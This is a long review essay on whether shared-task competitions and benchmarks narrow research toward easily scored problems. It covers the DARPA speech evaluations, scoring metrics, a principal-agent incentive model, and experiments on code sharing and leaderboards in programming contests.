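# Shared-task competitions and the narrowing of research toward easily scored problems

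## What shared tasks are, and what it would mean for them to narrow a field

A shared task is a competition in which organisers fix a problem, a set of data and a scoring rule, and teams submit systems for comparison. Researchers in language, speech, vision and information retrieval use the format routinely, and it has spread to structural biology, medicine and sociology. A newcomer can download the data, build a system and find out within weeks how it compares with those of established laboratories.

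Critics worry that shared tasks favour problems whose answers are easy to score. Entries have to be marked, preferably by computer, and this is easiest when the answers are labels or numbers. If publication and prestige follow the rankings, researchers may drift toward such problems and neglect those that take many years or have open-ended answers that require judgement to assess. Some of the concern comes from people who helped to build the system. Kenneth Church, for example, co-founded the organisation behind one of the first conferences for statistical work on language. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) thought their field was better off with evaluation than without it, but feared that papers now succeeded or failed on their scores.

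### From the call to the ranking

The organisers, who may be academics, a government agency or a company, begin with a call for participation. It describes the problem with a few examples, gives a timetable and names the metric, the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Next they release training data, which pairs inputs with correct answers, and teams spend weeks or months building systems. Near the deadline the organisers publish a set of test inputs but withhold the answers. Each team runs its system on the inputs and returns the outputs, which the organisers score and rank. In the academic series, teams then write short papers about their systems, the organisers write an overview, and the participants meet at a workshop.

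Commercial platforms run much the same sequence on a larger scale. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe a contest on Kaggle, a platform hosted by Google, to tell students' essays from essays by language models. By December 2023 it had drawn 2,516 teams and more than 38,900 entries, about fifteen per team, and offered over $110,000 in prizes. Organisers hide the answers partly because teams enter repeatedly. A team that could score itself on the final test set fifteen times could tune its system to the quirks of those particular essays.

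A standing benchmark has most of the same parts as a shared task but no deadline, and often no organiser. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) list four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks systems by score. Researchers usually score their own systems and report the results in papers for as long as the community stays interested. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark partly by its community, so that a dataset and metric become a benchmark when researchers adopt them as a common framework for comparing methods.

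Often nobody decides that this should happen. In Orr and Kang's account, one team picks a dataset because it is handy, the team's model succeeds, and everyone who then wants to claim the state of the art, meaning the best score so far, has to use the same dataset. Contests contribute to this process because their data can stay in use long after they end. The CoNLL-2003 data came from a 2003 shared task on finding names in text. Nearly two decades later, *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (Ruder, 2021) still illustrated current practice by comparing the three best systems on that dataset.

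### How the format began

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a caustic letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* about speech recognition, the automatic transcription of speech. He compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" and accused the field of winning money through glamour. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson draw on interviews and archives to argue that Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

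DARPA, the research agency of the US military, returned to speech research in the mid-1980s and wanted results it could check. In 1985 the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in which laboratories would try for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen, the winner would get the grant, and everyone would share their methods. Charles Wayne, another programme manager, put the plan into practice, and it became known as the Common Task Framework. Raji and colleagues list its elements as public training data, a group of enrolled competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their submissions. Researchers grumbled that it was like being back in first grade, but Church and Hestness recall that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. In an abstract for the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science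 (AAAS 2011), a speaker recalled that the common tasks began as insurance against fraud. The speaker suggested that their most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster scientific communication.

Parts of the idea predate DARPA's involvement. In the early 1960s W. H. Highleyman, a Bell Labs researcher, mailed a set of handwritten characters on punch cards to anyone who asked. Common data proved useful immediately. Orr and Kang report that one method, whose inventors had recorded 78.4% accuracy, reached only 19.6% when Highleyman and a colleague reran it on their own characters. Information retrieval, the study of search, had also used common test collections since the 1960s. DARPA added money, a schedule and an official scorer.

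The usual founding story is about the first DARPA evaluation, in 1987. Koch and Peterson describe a match between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. The BBN system used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. It won narrowly, then won decisively the next year, after five more teams had joined.

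The first round looks much less like a direct contest in the records of the US National Bureau of Standards, which ran the tests. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) allowed each laboratory to use its own scoring software. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) shows that the laboratories also processed different recordings. BBN reported on 100 sentences from four speakers, on whose voices it had trained its system. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported on another 100 sentences from ten speakers whose voices its system had not been trained on, which is a harder problem. The narrow margin is therefore weak evidence about whether statistical or rule-based systems worked better. A smaller live test was a fairer comparison, since the same three visitors read scripts aloud at both laboratories. The bureau did not give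 both kinds of system the same recorded test set, 300 sentences from twelve speakers, and standard scoring software until June 1988.

The format then spread quickly. Language researchers used it in the Message Understanding Conferences and later in SENSEVAL, a contest on word meanings that grew into the SemEval series. The Text REtrieval Conference brought it to information retrieval in 1992, and a government programme brought it to face recognition in 1993. Companies eventually rivalled the government as sponsors.

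### Outputs and metrics

What a metric can do depends on the form of answer a task asks for, called the output type. The table pairs the main output types with common ways of scoring them.

| Output type | Example | Common metric |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | The part of speech of a word | Accuracy, F1 |
| Number | A predicted film rating | Root-mean-square error, Pearson correlation |
| Ranked list | Documents for a search query | Precision and recall |
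| Transcript | The words in a recording | Word error rate |
| Graph | The grammatical tree of a sentence | Precision and recall over its parts |
| Program | Code written to a specification | Share of tests passed |
| Passage of text | A translation, a summary, a reply | Word overlap with a reference text, or human ratings |

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. It belongs to a family of metrics that average an error over the test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as follows, here for a model $f$ and $n$ test items with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$:

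$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ gives the error on one item. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. If it is the squared difference between the predicted and the true number, the average is the mean squared error. Its square root is the root-mean-square error, which has the same units as the quantity predicted:

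$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2}$$

An average of this kind estimates how well a system would do on new cases of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the test data were not used to build the system, the items are drawn independently from one source, and there are enough of them. A broader conclusion, such as that image recognition in general has improved, needs further argument.

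Pearson correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values. With $p_i$ for the predictions, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores constant offsets. Suppose three essays deserve marks of 2, 4 and 6 and a system gives them 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is 1, but the root-mean-square error is 3. An organiser who chooses between these metrics is deciding whether getting the order right is enough.

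Precision, recall and F1 suit tasks in which the interesting label is rare. Precision is the share of the items a system flagged that deserved it, and recall is the share of the deserving items that it flagged. With $TP$ for correct flags, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses,

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 50 of 1,000 online comments are abusive and a system flags 40 comments, 30 of them correctly, it has made 10 false alarms and missed 20 abusive comments. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67. Its accuracy is 97%, but a system that never flags anything would have 95% accuracy and an F1 of zero.

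The calculation works because the organisers have a list of the comments that count. Summaries have no such list, and the nearest substitute is to treat the words of a reference summary as the items to find. If the reference summary is "The council rejected the new bridge" and a system writes "The council approved the new bridge", five of the system's six words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. Another system correctly writes "Councillors voted against building the crossing", but only one of its six words matches, so its F1 is 0.17. The standard text metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count overlapping word sequences in more careful ways, but a faithful paraphrase can still score lower than a fluent but false sentence. Dialogue is even harder to score, because the best reply may be a question whose value depends on what the other person says next, which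 no reference text written in advance can contain.

Even a labeling task can have several reasonable answers. Church and Hestness show a picture in which a system might label one region "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat", "hat" or "head". The answer key lists only one of these, so the other four count as errors.

Shared tasks can include problems with open-ended output, but scoring them costs more. Translation contests can supply several reference translations or ask people to judge the outputs. Yvette Graham, writing for the OECD, describes contests in which teams translate fresh documents from the web and large numbers of human assessors rate the results blind. A set of labels is paid for once and can then be used to score every later system almost for free, while human ratings must be paid for again with each batch of entries. Outside the contests, researchers mostly use cheap automatic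 scoring. Ruder cites a finding that 82% of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020 used BLEU alone, although other researchers had proposed 108 alternative metrics over the previous decade, many of them closer to human judgement.

### Easy to score, easy to solve, quick to finish

An easily scored problem is one whose answers a fixed rule can check quickly and automatically. The problem itself may still be very hard. According to Ruder, systems took more than fifteen years to pass human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, but only about a year on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, two later tests of language understanding. A computer can score all four in moments. Other tasks are easy to do but hard to score, such as writing a decent letter of condolence, which most adults can do but no formula can grade.

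Before a program can score results, somebody also has to decide how to count words and errors. For the 1988 speech tests, Pallett had to decide whether "San Diego" was one word or two, and whether to penalize a system for confusing words that sound the same. He excused such confusions when the system had no grammar to help it, reversing the 1987 practice. He still counted "max" for "maximum" as an error, along with a dropped "the", although some participants argued that most such omissions left the meaning intact.

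Even a task that looks easy to score, such as part-of-speech tagging, can lack a reliable metric. Church and Hestness report that human judges agree with one another about as often as tagging systems agree with the judges. The metric therefore does not separate system errors from differences of opinion between competent people, and they think this has held the problem back for decades.

Easily scored problems can be long-term ones. Ruder relays the linguist Mark Liberman's view that research that will take decades needs metrics that are quick to compute, which may be crude provided they point in roughly the right direction. Word error rate, for example, divides the number of substituted, missing and inserted words by the length of the correct transcript, as if every word mattered equally. A product close to release needs a metric fitted to its users, because some mistakes matter far more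 to them than others. On this view, quick scoring developed alongside long-term work. Annual contest deadlines can still push a team toward shorter-term work, but that effect comes from the schedule and would need its own evidence.

### Five claims inside one complaint

The complaint that competitions narrow research bundles together five claims. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

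Organisers may offer fewer kinds of task. A researcher could test this by listing every task in a series such as SemEval, sorting the tasks by output type and subject, and checking whether the variety falls over the years. Counting the tasks alone would mislead, because a series can double in size and still lose variety if all the new tasks have labels as their output.

Entrants may cluster on a few tasks even if organisers offer a wide range. Researchers can look for this by comparing the number of teams per task with the kind of output each task requires. But tasks also differ in the time, skill, data and computing a newcomer needs to submit a first system. Labelling tasks tend to come with ready-made code, so they may attract many teams more because they are easy to enter than because they are easy to score. A convincing study would compare tasks that are similarly hard to enter but require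 different outputs, and would also account for prizes and fashionable subjects.

Papers may cluster on a few datasets, whether or not those datasets came from a contest. Counting how many papers use each dataset can show this, and the Gini coefficient summarizes the counts in one number, from 0 when all datasets are used equally to 1 when a single dataset gets all the use. Benchmarks are meant to concentrate research to some degree, and the laboratories of March 1987 were not concentrated enough. A high coefficient at one moment is therefore weak evidence of narrowing. Stronger evidence would be a rising coefficient, or a mismatch between the popular datasets and the problems that papers claim to address.

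A field may narrow in its methods, with more researchers using the same approach. The evidence would be the share of papers using each approach over time, and Koch and Peterson assembled such a record from 90,000 papers to support their thesis that deep learning became a monoculture. Methods can converge while the field still works on a wide range of problems, as when one language model translates, summarises and answers questions. They can also converge because researchers learn what works. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report to DARPA, describes the team's surprise at finding that their system did best with a single pronunciation for each word, and worse when they added alternatives from a limited set of phonological rules. They told their competitors at Carnegie Mellon, whose newer system, Sphinx,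 improved dramatically once it dropped its alternative pronunciations, which made the two systems more alike.

Shared tasks may crowd out other work, meaning that it shrinks because effort moves elsewhere. This is the most serious claim and the hardest to establish. Koch and Peterson treat a constant number of papers on an older method as an effective decline, since the field around it was growing exponentially. Suppose 100 papers a year use some method while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000. The method's share falls from 10% to 2%, even if nobody abandons it. The counts would be the same whether the 4,000 extra papers came from people who joined because a contest made it easy and would never have worked on the method, or from students who would have taken it up a decade earlier.

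Fixed resources make it more plausible that shared tasks displace other research, because a conference with a set number of slots, or a funder with a set budget, can take on new work only by turning other work away. Looking back in 2011 on the revival of statistical methods he had championed, Church wrote that "there is no longer much room for anything else". His support for those methods gives the remark some weight, but it is still one person's impression.

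Researchers can show by counting whether task variety fell, whether entrants or papers clustered, and whether methods converged. Showing that competitions caused any of these changes requires further evidence. Crowding out is a causal claim by definition, because it means the field differs from what it would have been without competitions. Nobody can observe what the field would have been, so researchers have to use substitutes. They can compare the field with a similar one that never held contests, compare it before and after its first contest, or run an experiment that assigns some people to compete and others to work without a ranking.

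## Theory: why researchers might move toward problems that are easy to score

Employers can often measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that either side could be right, depending on whether the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's effort. Researchers who divide their time between a scored contest and an open-ended problem are in a similar position.

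### Paying for part of a job

In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort, such as test scores, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of the signal. The worker chooses the efforts that bring the best return after subtracting their cost, and the employer, anticipating this, looks for the best α. If only task 1 produces a signal, that rate is

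$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from extra effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises, and $C_{12}$ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The worker's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the random error in the signal. If the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best rate falls, because a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

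Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for home repairs. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without those qualities, and the contractor finds working on them no more or less burdensome than working on speed. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality would then lead the contractor to put all effort into speed, so the best contract pays a flat fee. This assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some without a bonus, which is easy to believe of researchers.

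Now take a researcher who puts effort $a$ into a scored task and $b$ into an open-ended one, with the payoff

$$U = \alpha a + v b - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) - s\,ab$$

Here α is the reward for each unit of scored work, counting publications, prizes and job offers, and $v$ is the reward for open-ended work, which may be mostly satisfaction. The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the last. The larger $s$ is, the more the two tasks compete. At the researcher's best choice, a little more effort on either task adds as much to the reward as to the cost, so $\alpha = a + sb$ and $v = b + sa$. Solving the two equations gives

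$$a = \frac{\alpha - s v}{1 - s^2},\qquad b = \frac{v - s\alpha}{1 - s^2}$$

The table sets $v$ at 1 throughout and raises only the reward for scored work.

| Reward α | Scored work $a$, if $s = 0.5$ | Open-ended work $b$, if $s = 0.5$ | $b$, if $s = 0$ | $b$, if $s = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

When the two kinds of work compete for the researcher's effort, doubling the reward for scored work, α, from 1 to 2 eliminates open-ended work, even though the reward for open-ended work has not changed. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 2. Suppose the field gains 2 from each unit of either kind of work. After adding the researcher's satisfaction and subtracting the cost of effort, the net gain falls from 2.67 to 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with an error-free signal, also gives a best rate of 1, half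 of what a unit of scored work is worth.

If $s$ is zero, the size of the contest's reward doesn't affect how much open-ended work the researcher does. If $s$ is negative, a larger reward leads to more open-ended work, as when a team builds a grammar parser for a competition and then uses it to study dialogue. The sign probably depends on the period. In the month before a deadline, contest work takes time away from open-ended work, but over a career the skills learned in contests may help with open-ended work.

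Even if efforts compete, open-ended work shrinks across a field only if the number of researchers is more or less fixed. If 100 researchers each do 0.67 units of open-ended work, the total is 67. When α rises to 1.5, each does 0.33 and the total falls to 33. But if the higher reward also attracts 100 newcomers with the same tastes, the total returns to 67, although the share of effort that goes to open-ended problems still drops from 50% to 20%.

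Unlike the model, research has no single employer. Reviewers, hiring committees, funders and sponsors each contribute to α, and nobody is responsible for setting it at the level that suits the field. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a remedy that needs no change in the total reward. They show that an employer with two workers does best to give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. A funder could similarly run contests for some groups and give others long grants without rankings, though researchers who can choose their jobs may still drift toward whichever option is better rewarded.

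Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from firms. Electronics companies, for instance, tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory of how employers write contracts. Experiments on contests are better evidence on the separate question of whether people who could be exploring turn to whatever earns a score.

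### Cheap entry, safe papers and cheap grading

Scored work is easy to start. A newcomer to an established benchmark can find the data, the scoring script and other people's code online. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, estimates that a researcher in such a field can be running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. The advantage grows with use, since each team leaves code and tuned settings for the next. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how this happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Over nearly a decade, developers wrote software that made it faster and faster to build models on ImageNet. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, appears in more than 15,000 papers.

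An open-ended problem usually comes with none of this, and a researcher may spend the first year deciding what would count as an answer. Organisers could lower this barrier by supplying starter code for summarising tasks too. SemEval's records of which tasks attract teams give some idea of how much the barrier matters.

Publication raises the reward for scored work. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new algorithm is accepted mainly for beating the state of the art on a benchmark. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, note that reviewers may reject a model that fails to do so. This makes small improvements the safe choice. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 90%. One project has a 60% chance of raising it to 90.5%, and another has a 15% chance of raising it to 95%. The second project has a larger expected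 gain, 0.75 points against 0.3. But if any new best score earns a paper and nothing else does, the first is four times as likely to produce one, and a student who needs a paper this year will choose it. A contest with a single prize can have the opposite effect, because a team that expects to finish fifth loses little by trying a riskier approach.

The convention also leaves little room for negative results. Recht's *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) observes that machine learning researchers value papers showing that one thing is predictable from another, but give no standing to papers arguing that it is not, because somebody can always change the rules slightly and succeed. Diaz-Rodriguez's *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models and elaborate training as signs of depth and undervalue small experiments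 that isolate a cause. Both are judgements from inside the field, and a count of rejected papers would be better evidence.

Organisers have their own reason to prefer labelling tasks, since they pay for the labels only once. If they can afford 10,000 human judgements, they can label 10,000 test items once each. Hardt's group proved that one label per item is optimal for ranking systems when annotators are unreliable, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In a summarising task, each team's summaries must be judged separately, so fifty teams would have to share the 10,000 judgements, at 200 summaries each.

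Organisers can now use language models as graders, which narrows the gap between easily scored problems and those that need human judgement. Hardt warns that such graders are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct the bias with a few human labels, but when the systems under test are at least as good as the grader, even the best correction improves the result no more than doubling the number of human labels would. This suggests that organisers who test the strongest systems could at most halve what they spend on human judgement.

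Ranking by score also affects which solutions people build once they have chosen a problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that extra accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it moves a system up the ranking, whereas users benefit from any gain. Users are also affected by a model's size, energy use and delay, and they suffer when it fails on unusual inputs or serves some groups badly. Suppose a simple statistical model scores 78% on some task, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. Some users would be glad of a small model at 85%, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build one. On the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most entries were large models that scored above 85%.

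This effect has limits, because users create incentives too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that researchers built models that are cheaper to run without any encouragement from rankings. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and retains 97% of its language understanding. A company that pays for computing every day will look for such a model whatever the leaderboard shows. Research that may become useful in twenty years has no such customers, so there is less to offset the rankings' influence.

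### What the competitive system achieved

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, credits competitions with much of the recent progress in machine learning, but only when researchers also share their data and share code that others can rerun. The competitions have a fixed metric and a public leaderboard. Donoho calls the result of combining all three practices "frictionless reproducibility". Without the competition, researchers can explore the data together but have no common score to improve. Without the code, as in the $1 million Netflix contest on film ratings, they learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. Without the data, as in much clinical research, they cannot check one another's claims.

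Donoho supports this with history. Challenges repeatedly brought systems from poor performance to human level on faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text. The techniques differed from decade to decade, so the challenge format should get more credit than any one method. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, calls a culture of frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of progress in machine learning. These are informed opinions from long-time participants, but the comparison between fields is loose. The fields that adopted challenges early may have had problems that already suited scoring, and they might have advanced quickly anyway.

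Donoho found the DARPA-style challenge, in which a formula picks the winner, radically clear but narrow. When he gathered a dataset for a challenge at a statistics meeting in 1983, a challenge could simply ask analysts to understand the data or show an interesting view of them. By simulating data, organisers can widen the range of problems that a formula can score. One group wanted better ways to find subgroups of patients in clinical trials, but real trial data come with no answer key. The group simulated trials in which it knew the true subgroups, offered a first prize of $30,000, and drew more than 100 competitors. A good simulation of the truth can therefore make an open-ended problem easy to score, though nobody has found one for writing letters of condolence.

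Hardt asks why benchmarks worked, given that researchers broke the statistical rules by testing on the same data thousands of times. He answers that benchmarks rank models reliably even though their scores do not carry over to other data. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. His group also built ImageNot, which has the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but takes its images from a noisy web crawl. When they trained the leading ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

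If so, clustering on a few datasets may do less harm than it appears to, since the method that wins on one is likely to win on others. The result covers image classification, though, so it cannot show whether classifying images was the right problem to work on. Hardt agrees with critics that benchmarks encourage narrow research objectives. He also thinks language models have made benchmark rankings less reliable. Nobody outside the developers knows what text the models were trained on, and adding weak models to a popular benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order of the top models.

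### Ideas that score badly at first

In a 2024 commentary on Donoho, Recht compared machine learning to a vast evolutionary search that pursues the goals "where hill climbing is possible" and neglects the rest. Hill climbing means making small changes one at a time and keeping those that raise the score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* and develop the point about neglected goals. They agree that benchmarking succeeded, but they worry about ideas whose value appears late. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one function and later served another, as when bones from the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear.

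They argue that some ideas must survive a period of competing badly before they become important. When one selection rule dominates, such ideas lose the people, money and venues they need to survive. In their view, this loss is growing more serious because AI researchers increasingly want systems that are aligned with human values, interpretable and safe, and these goals lack the ground truth that made benchmarks work.

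Examples of ideas that became important late are easy to find. Neural networks looked weaker than a rival method, the support vector machine, on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and returned when researchers had more data and faster chips. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. But these examples are all successes, and nobody knows how many neglected ideas deserved their neglect. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot tell in advance which neglected ideas will succeed.

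Some ideas also need more than others to survive. The graphics chips that made large neural networks practical survived because they had a market in graphics. The Finnish thesis could survive in a library, and researchers in other fields developed related methods independently. Neural networks needed researchers who kept training students to work on them while they were out of fashion. The argument is strongest for methods like neural networks, which are lost when the community working on them disappears.

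The claim that a dominant rule removes such ideas is harder to support, since the ideas in these histories survived. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other to produce realistic images. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it. Researchers published neural approaches to translation in 1997, and these displaced statistical systems only after 2014. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks put neural translation at a disadvantage because it had to match rivals that had been tuned for years. But they also say that it had to wait for computing power and data, and it would have had to wait for those even without a leaderboard. These cases are evidence of delay, but they cannot rule out that other ideas were lost entirely, because lost ideas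 would not appear in such histories.

Donoho unintentionally offers some support for this idea. Deep learning took off when a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. He believes other designs that were easier to explain and needed much less computing power could have won by the same margin and attracted the same investment if anyone had entered them. If he is right, a contest can lock a field into one of several good methods. Similarly, in formal models by Zollman (2007), which Lotfi and colleagues cite, densely connected groups of scientists reach agreement faster, but sparsely connected groups are more likely to agree on the right answer. A shared leaderboard connects researchers about as densely as possible.

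Even so, AI research has never had only one selection rule. Diaz-Rodriguez describes a second body of work that reviewers judge by the strength of its theorems, and some journals do not require gains on benchmarks. One of Lotfi and colleagues' own examples is attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, which came out of work on machine translation. Other researchers later adapted it to predict protein structures. Although translation researchers relied heavily on a crude word-overlap score, their field supplied a decisive idea to another, apparently because the two had stayed separate long enough to develop different problems and habits. If so, separate fields merging around the same contests is a greater danger than a single field running contests.

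The last step in the argument is that some problems lack an agreed ground truth. Whether a photograph shows a bird is a matter of fact, but people have to work out the criteria for alignment or fairness by deliberation, and they disagree. Some common definitions of fairness are incompatible under reasonable assumptions. After decades of using tests of ability, researchers were confident that better scores meant better systems. They have no comparable experience with refusal rates or bias scores, so those who compete on these measures may optimize for the wrong thing.

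Safety questions are harder to score than ordinary language tasks, but the difference is one of degree. Competent judges also disagree about the labels in ordinary language tests, and a sentence has many good translations. Some safety questions have plain answers, such as whether a program deleted a file that its user had told it to keep. The warning against optimising a score before anyone has validated it still holds, but it applies to any young benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues list awards for alignment and safety papers at major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and new teams at the leading laboratories, as signs that researchers' interests have shifted. These awards and teams also show that a field organised around benchmarks has found some room for such work.

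Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the innovations that benchmarks prevented, and they compare the problem to conservation. Biologists protect a variety of species as insurance because they cannot predict which will prove essential. The comparison is imperfect, since biologists can at least count the species that vanish. Lotfi and colleagues also argue that the stakes are lopsided, because the field wastes some effort if they are wrong but is discarding what it most needs if they are right. The amount of waste would depend on how many conference places and grants go to protected work, since each is taken from other work. Their proposals limit this waste by supporting unconventional projects for a fixed time and tracking what becomes of them. The tracking would also measure the share of uncompetitive ideas that later prove useful, a figure the argument lacks.

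## Experiments on contests, feedback and exploration

Economists have tested parts of this theory by changing the rules of a contest or what the contestants know. Some let competitors read one another's code or hid the scores from them. Others studied how people respond when a strong rival appears, or when they know in advance what one option is worth. The results provide a good deal of evidence about how people search for a solution, but much less about how they choose a problem.

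### Sharing code during a contest

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) report a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. The 733 members signed up knowing only that the problem concerned genomics. It came from Harvard Medical School, and the task was to write a program to work out which gene segments had formed each of 100,000 genomic sequences. A computer scored every submission on accuracy and speed.

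The organisers ranked the members by skill and split them at random into three matched groups of about 244. In one group, nobody could see a competitor's code until the contest ended. In another, everyone could read every program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group kept its code hidden for the first week and opened it for the second. All three groups saw live scores and ranks, so the experiment tests the effect of sharing code, not of having a leaderboard. Each group competed for $1,000 a week. Where code was open, half of that money went to people whose programs the winners said they had drawn on.

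Three specialists read all 654 submissions and noted which of ten techniques each used. Boudreau and Lakhani counted each distinct combination of techniques as one approach.

| | Code hidden | Hidden, then open | Code open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

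Open code reduced participation, and those who took part submitted about three programs each instead of seven and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. But the best results were much better with open code. The top tenth of competitors scored at least 94, compared with at least 47 when code was hidden.

The fall from 27 approaches to 19 is consistent with the claim that methods converge, but it partly reflects the open group's submitting only a third as many programs, since a group that submits less will probably try fewer approaches. Per submission, the open group was more varied, with one new approach for every five programs, compared with one for every twelve in the hidden-code group. It would help to know how many approaches the hidden-code group had tried after its first 99 submissions.

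The concentration of submissions on a few approaches is better evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani measured it by summing the squares of each approach's share of submissions, which gave 0.099 for hidden code and 0.149 for open code. These figures are equivalent to about ten and about seven equally popular approaches, respectively. Having fewer submissions raises this index slightly by chance, but not enough to explain the gap. With open code, competitors' scores also climbed together, close to the best score so far, while with hidden code they rose and fell independently.

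Each set of rules had only one group, so a single brilliant program could have shaped the outcome. The group that switched halfway fell between the other two on participation, submissions, approaches and best score, which is somewhat reassuring. Opening the code also changed two things at once, letting people copy and halving the prizes for finishing at the top.

A shared task usually resembles the hidden-code group until its deadline. A standing benchmark, where each team publishes code for the next to adapt, is closer to the open one. The code sharing that Donoho credits with so much progress may therefore both narrow methods and raise scores. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher scores may not carry over to problems with several promising approaches, where early agreement could fix everyone on a mediocre one. Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, describe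 a contest, with no comparison group, in which most entrants improved together "as a swarm" while a few isolated outliers achieved the best scores.

### Showing the scores

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, ran 44 ten-day contests on Kaggle that were identical except that half, chosen at random, displayed a live leaderboard. Each contest had five invited students from the University of Illinois, who had to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function. The most accurate student in each contest won a $50 gift card.

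Contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 submissions and a best score of about 0.22, compared with about 8 submissions and 0.16 for those without. Similar numbers of students entered, 3.5 per contest against 3.2, so the leaderboard worked mainly by getting entrants to keep submitting. However, the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback. If students could not see even their own scores, part of the effect comes from lacking a basic tool for improving a solution, not from being unable to see their rivals' scores.

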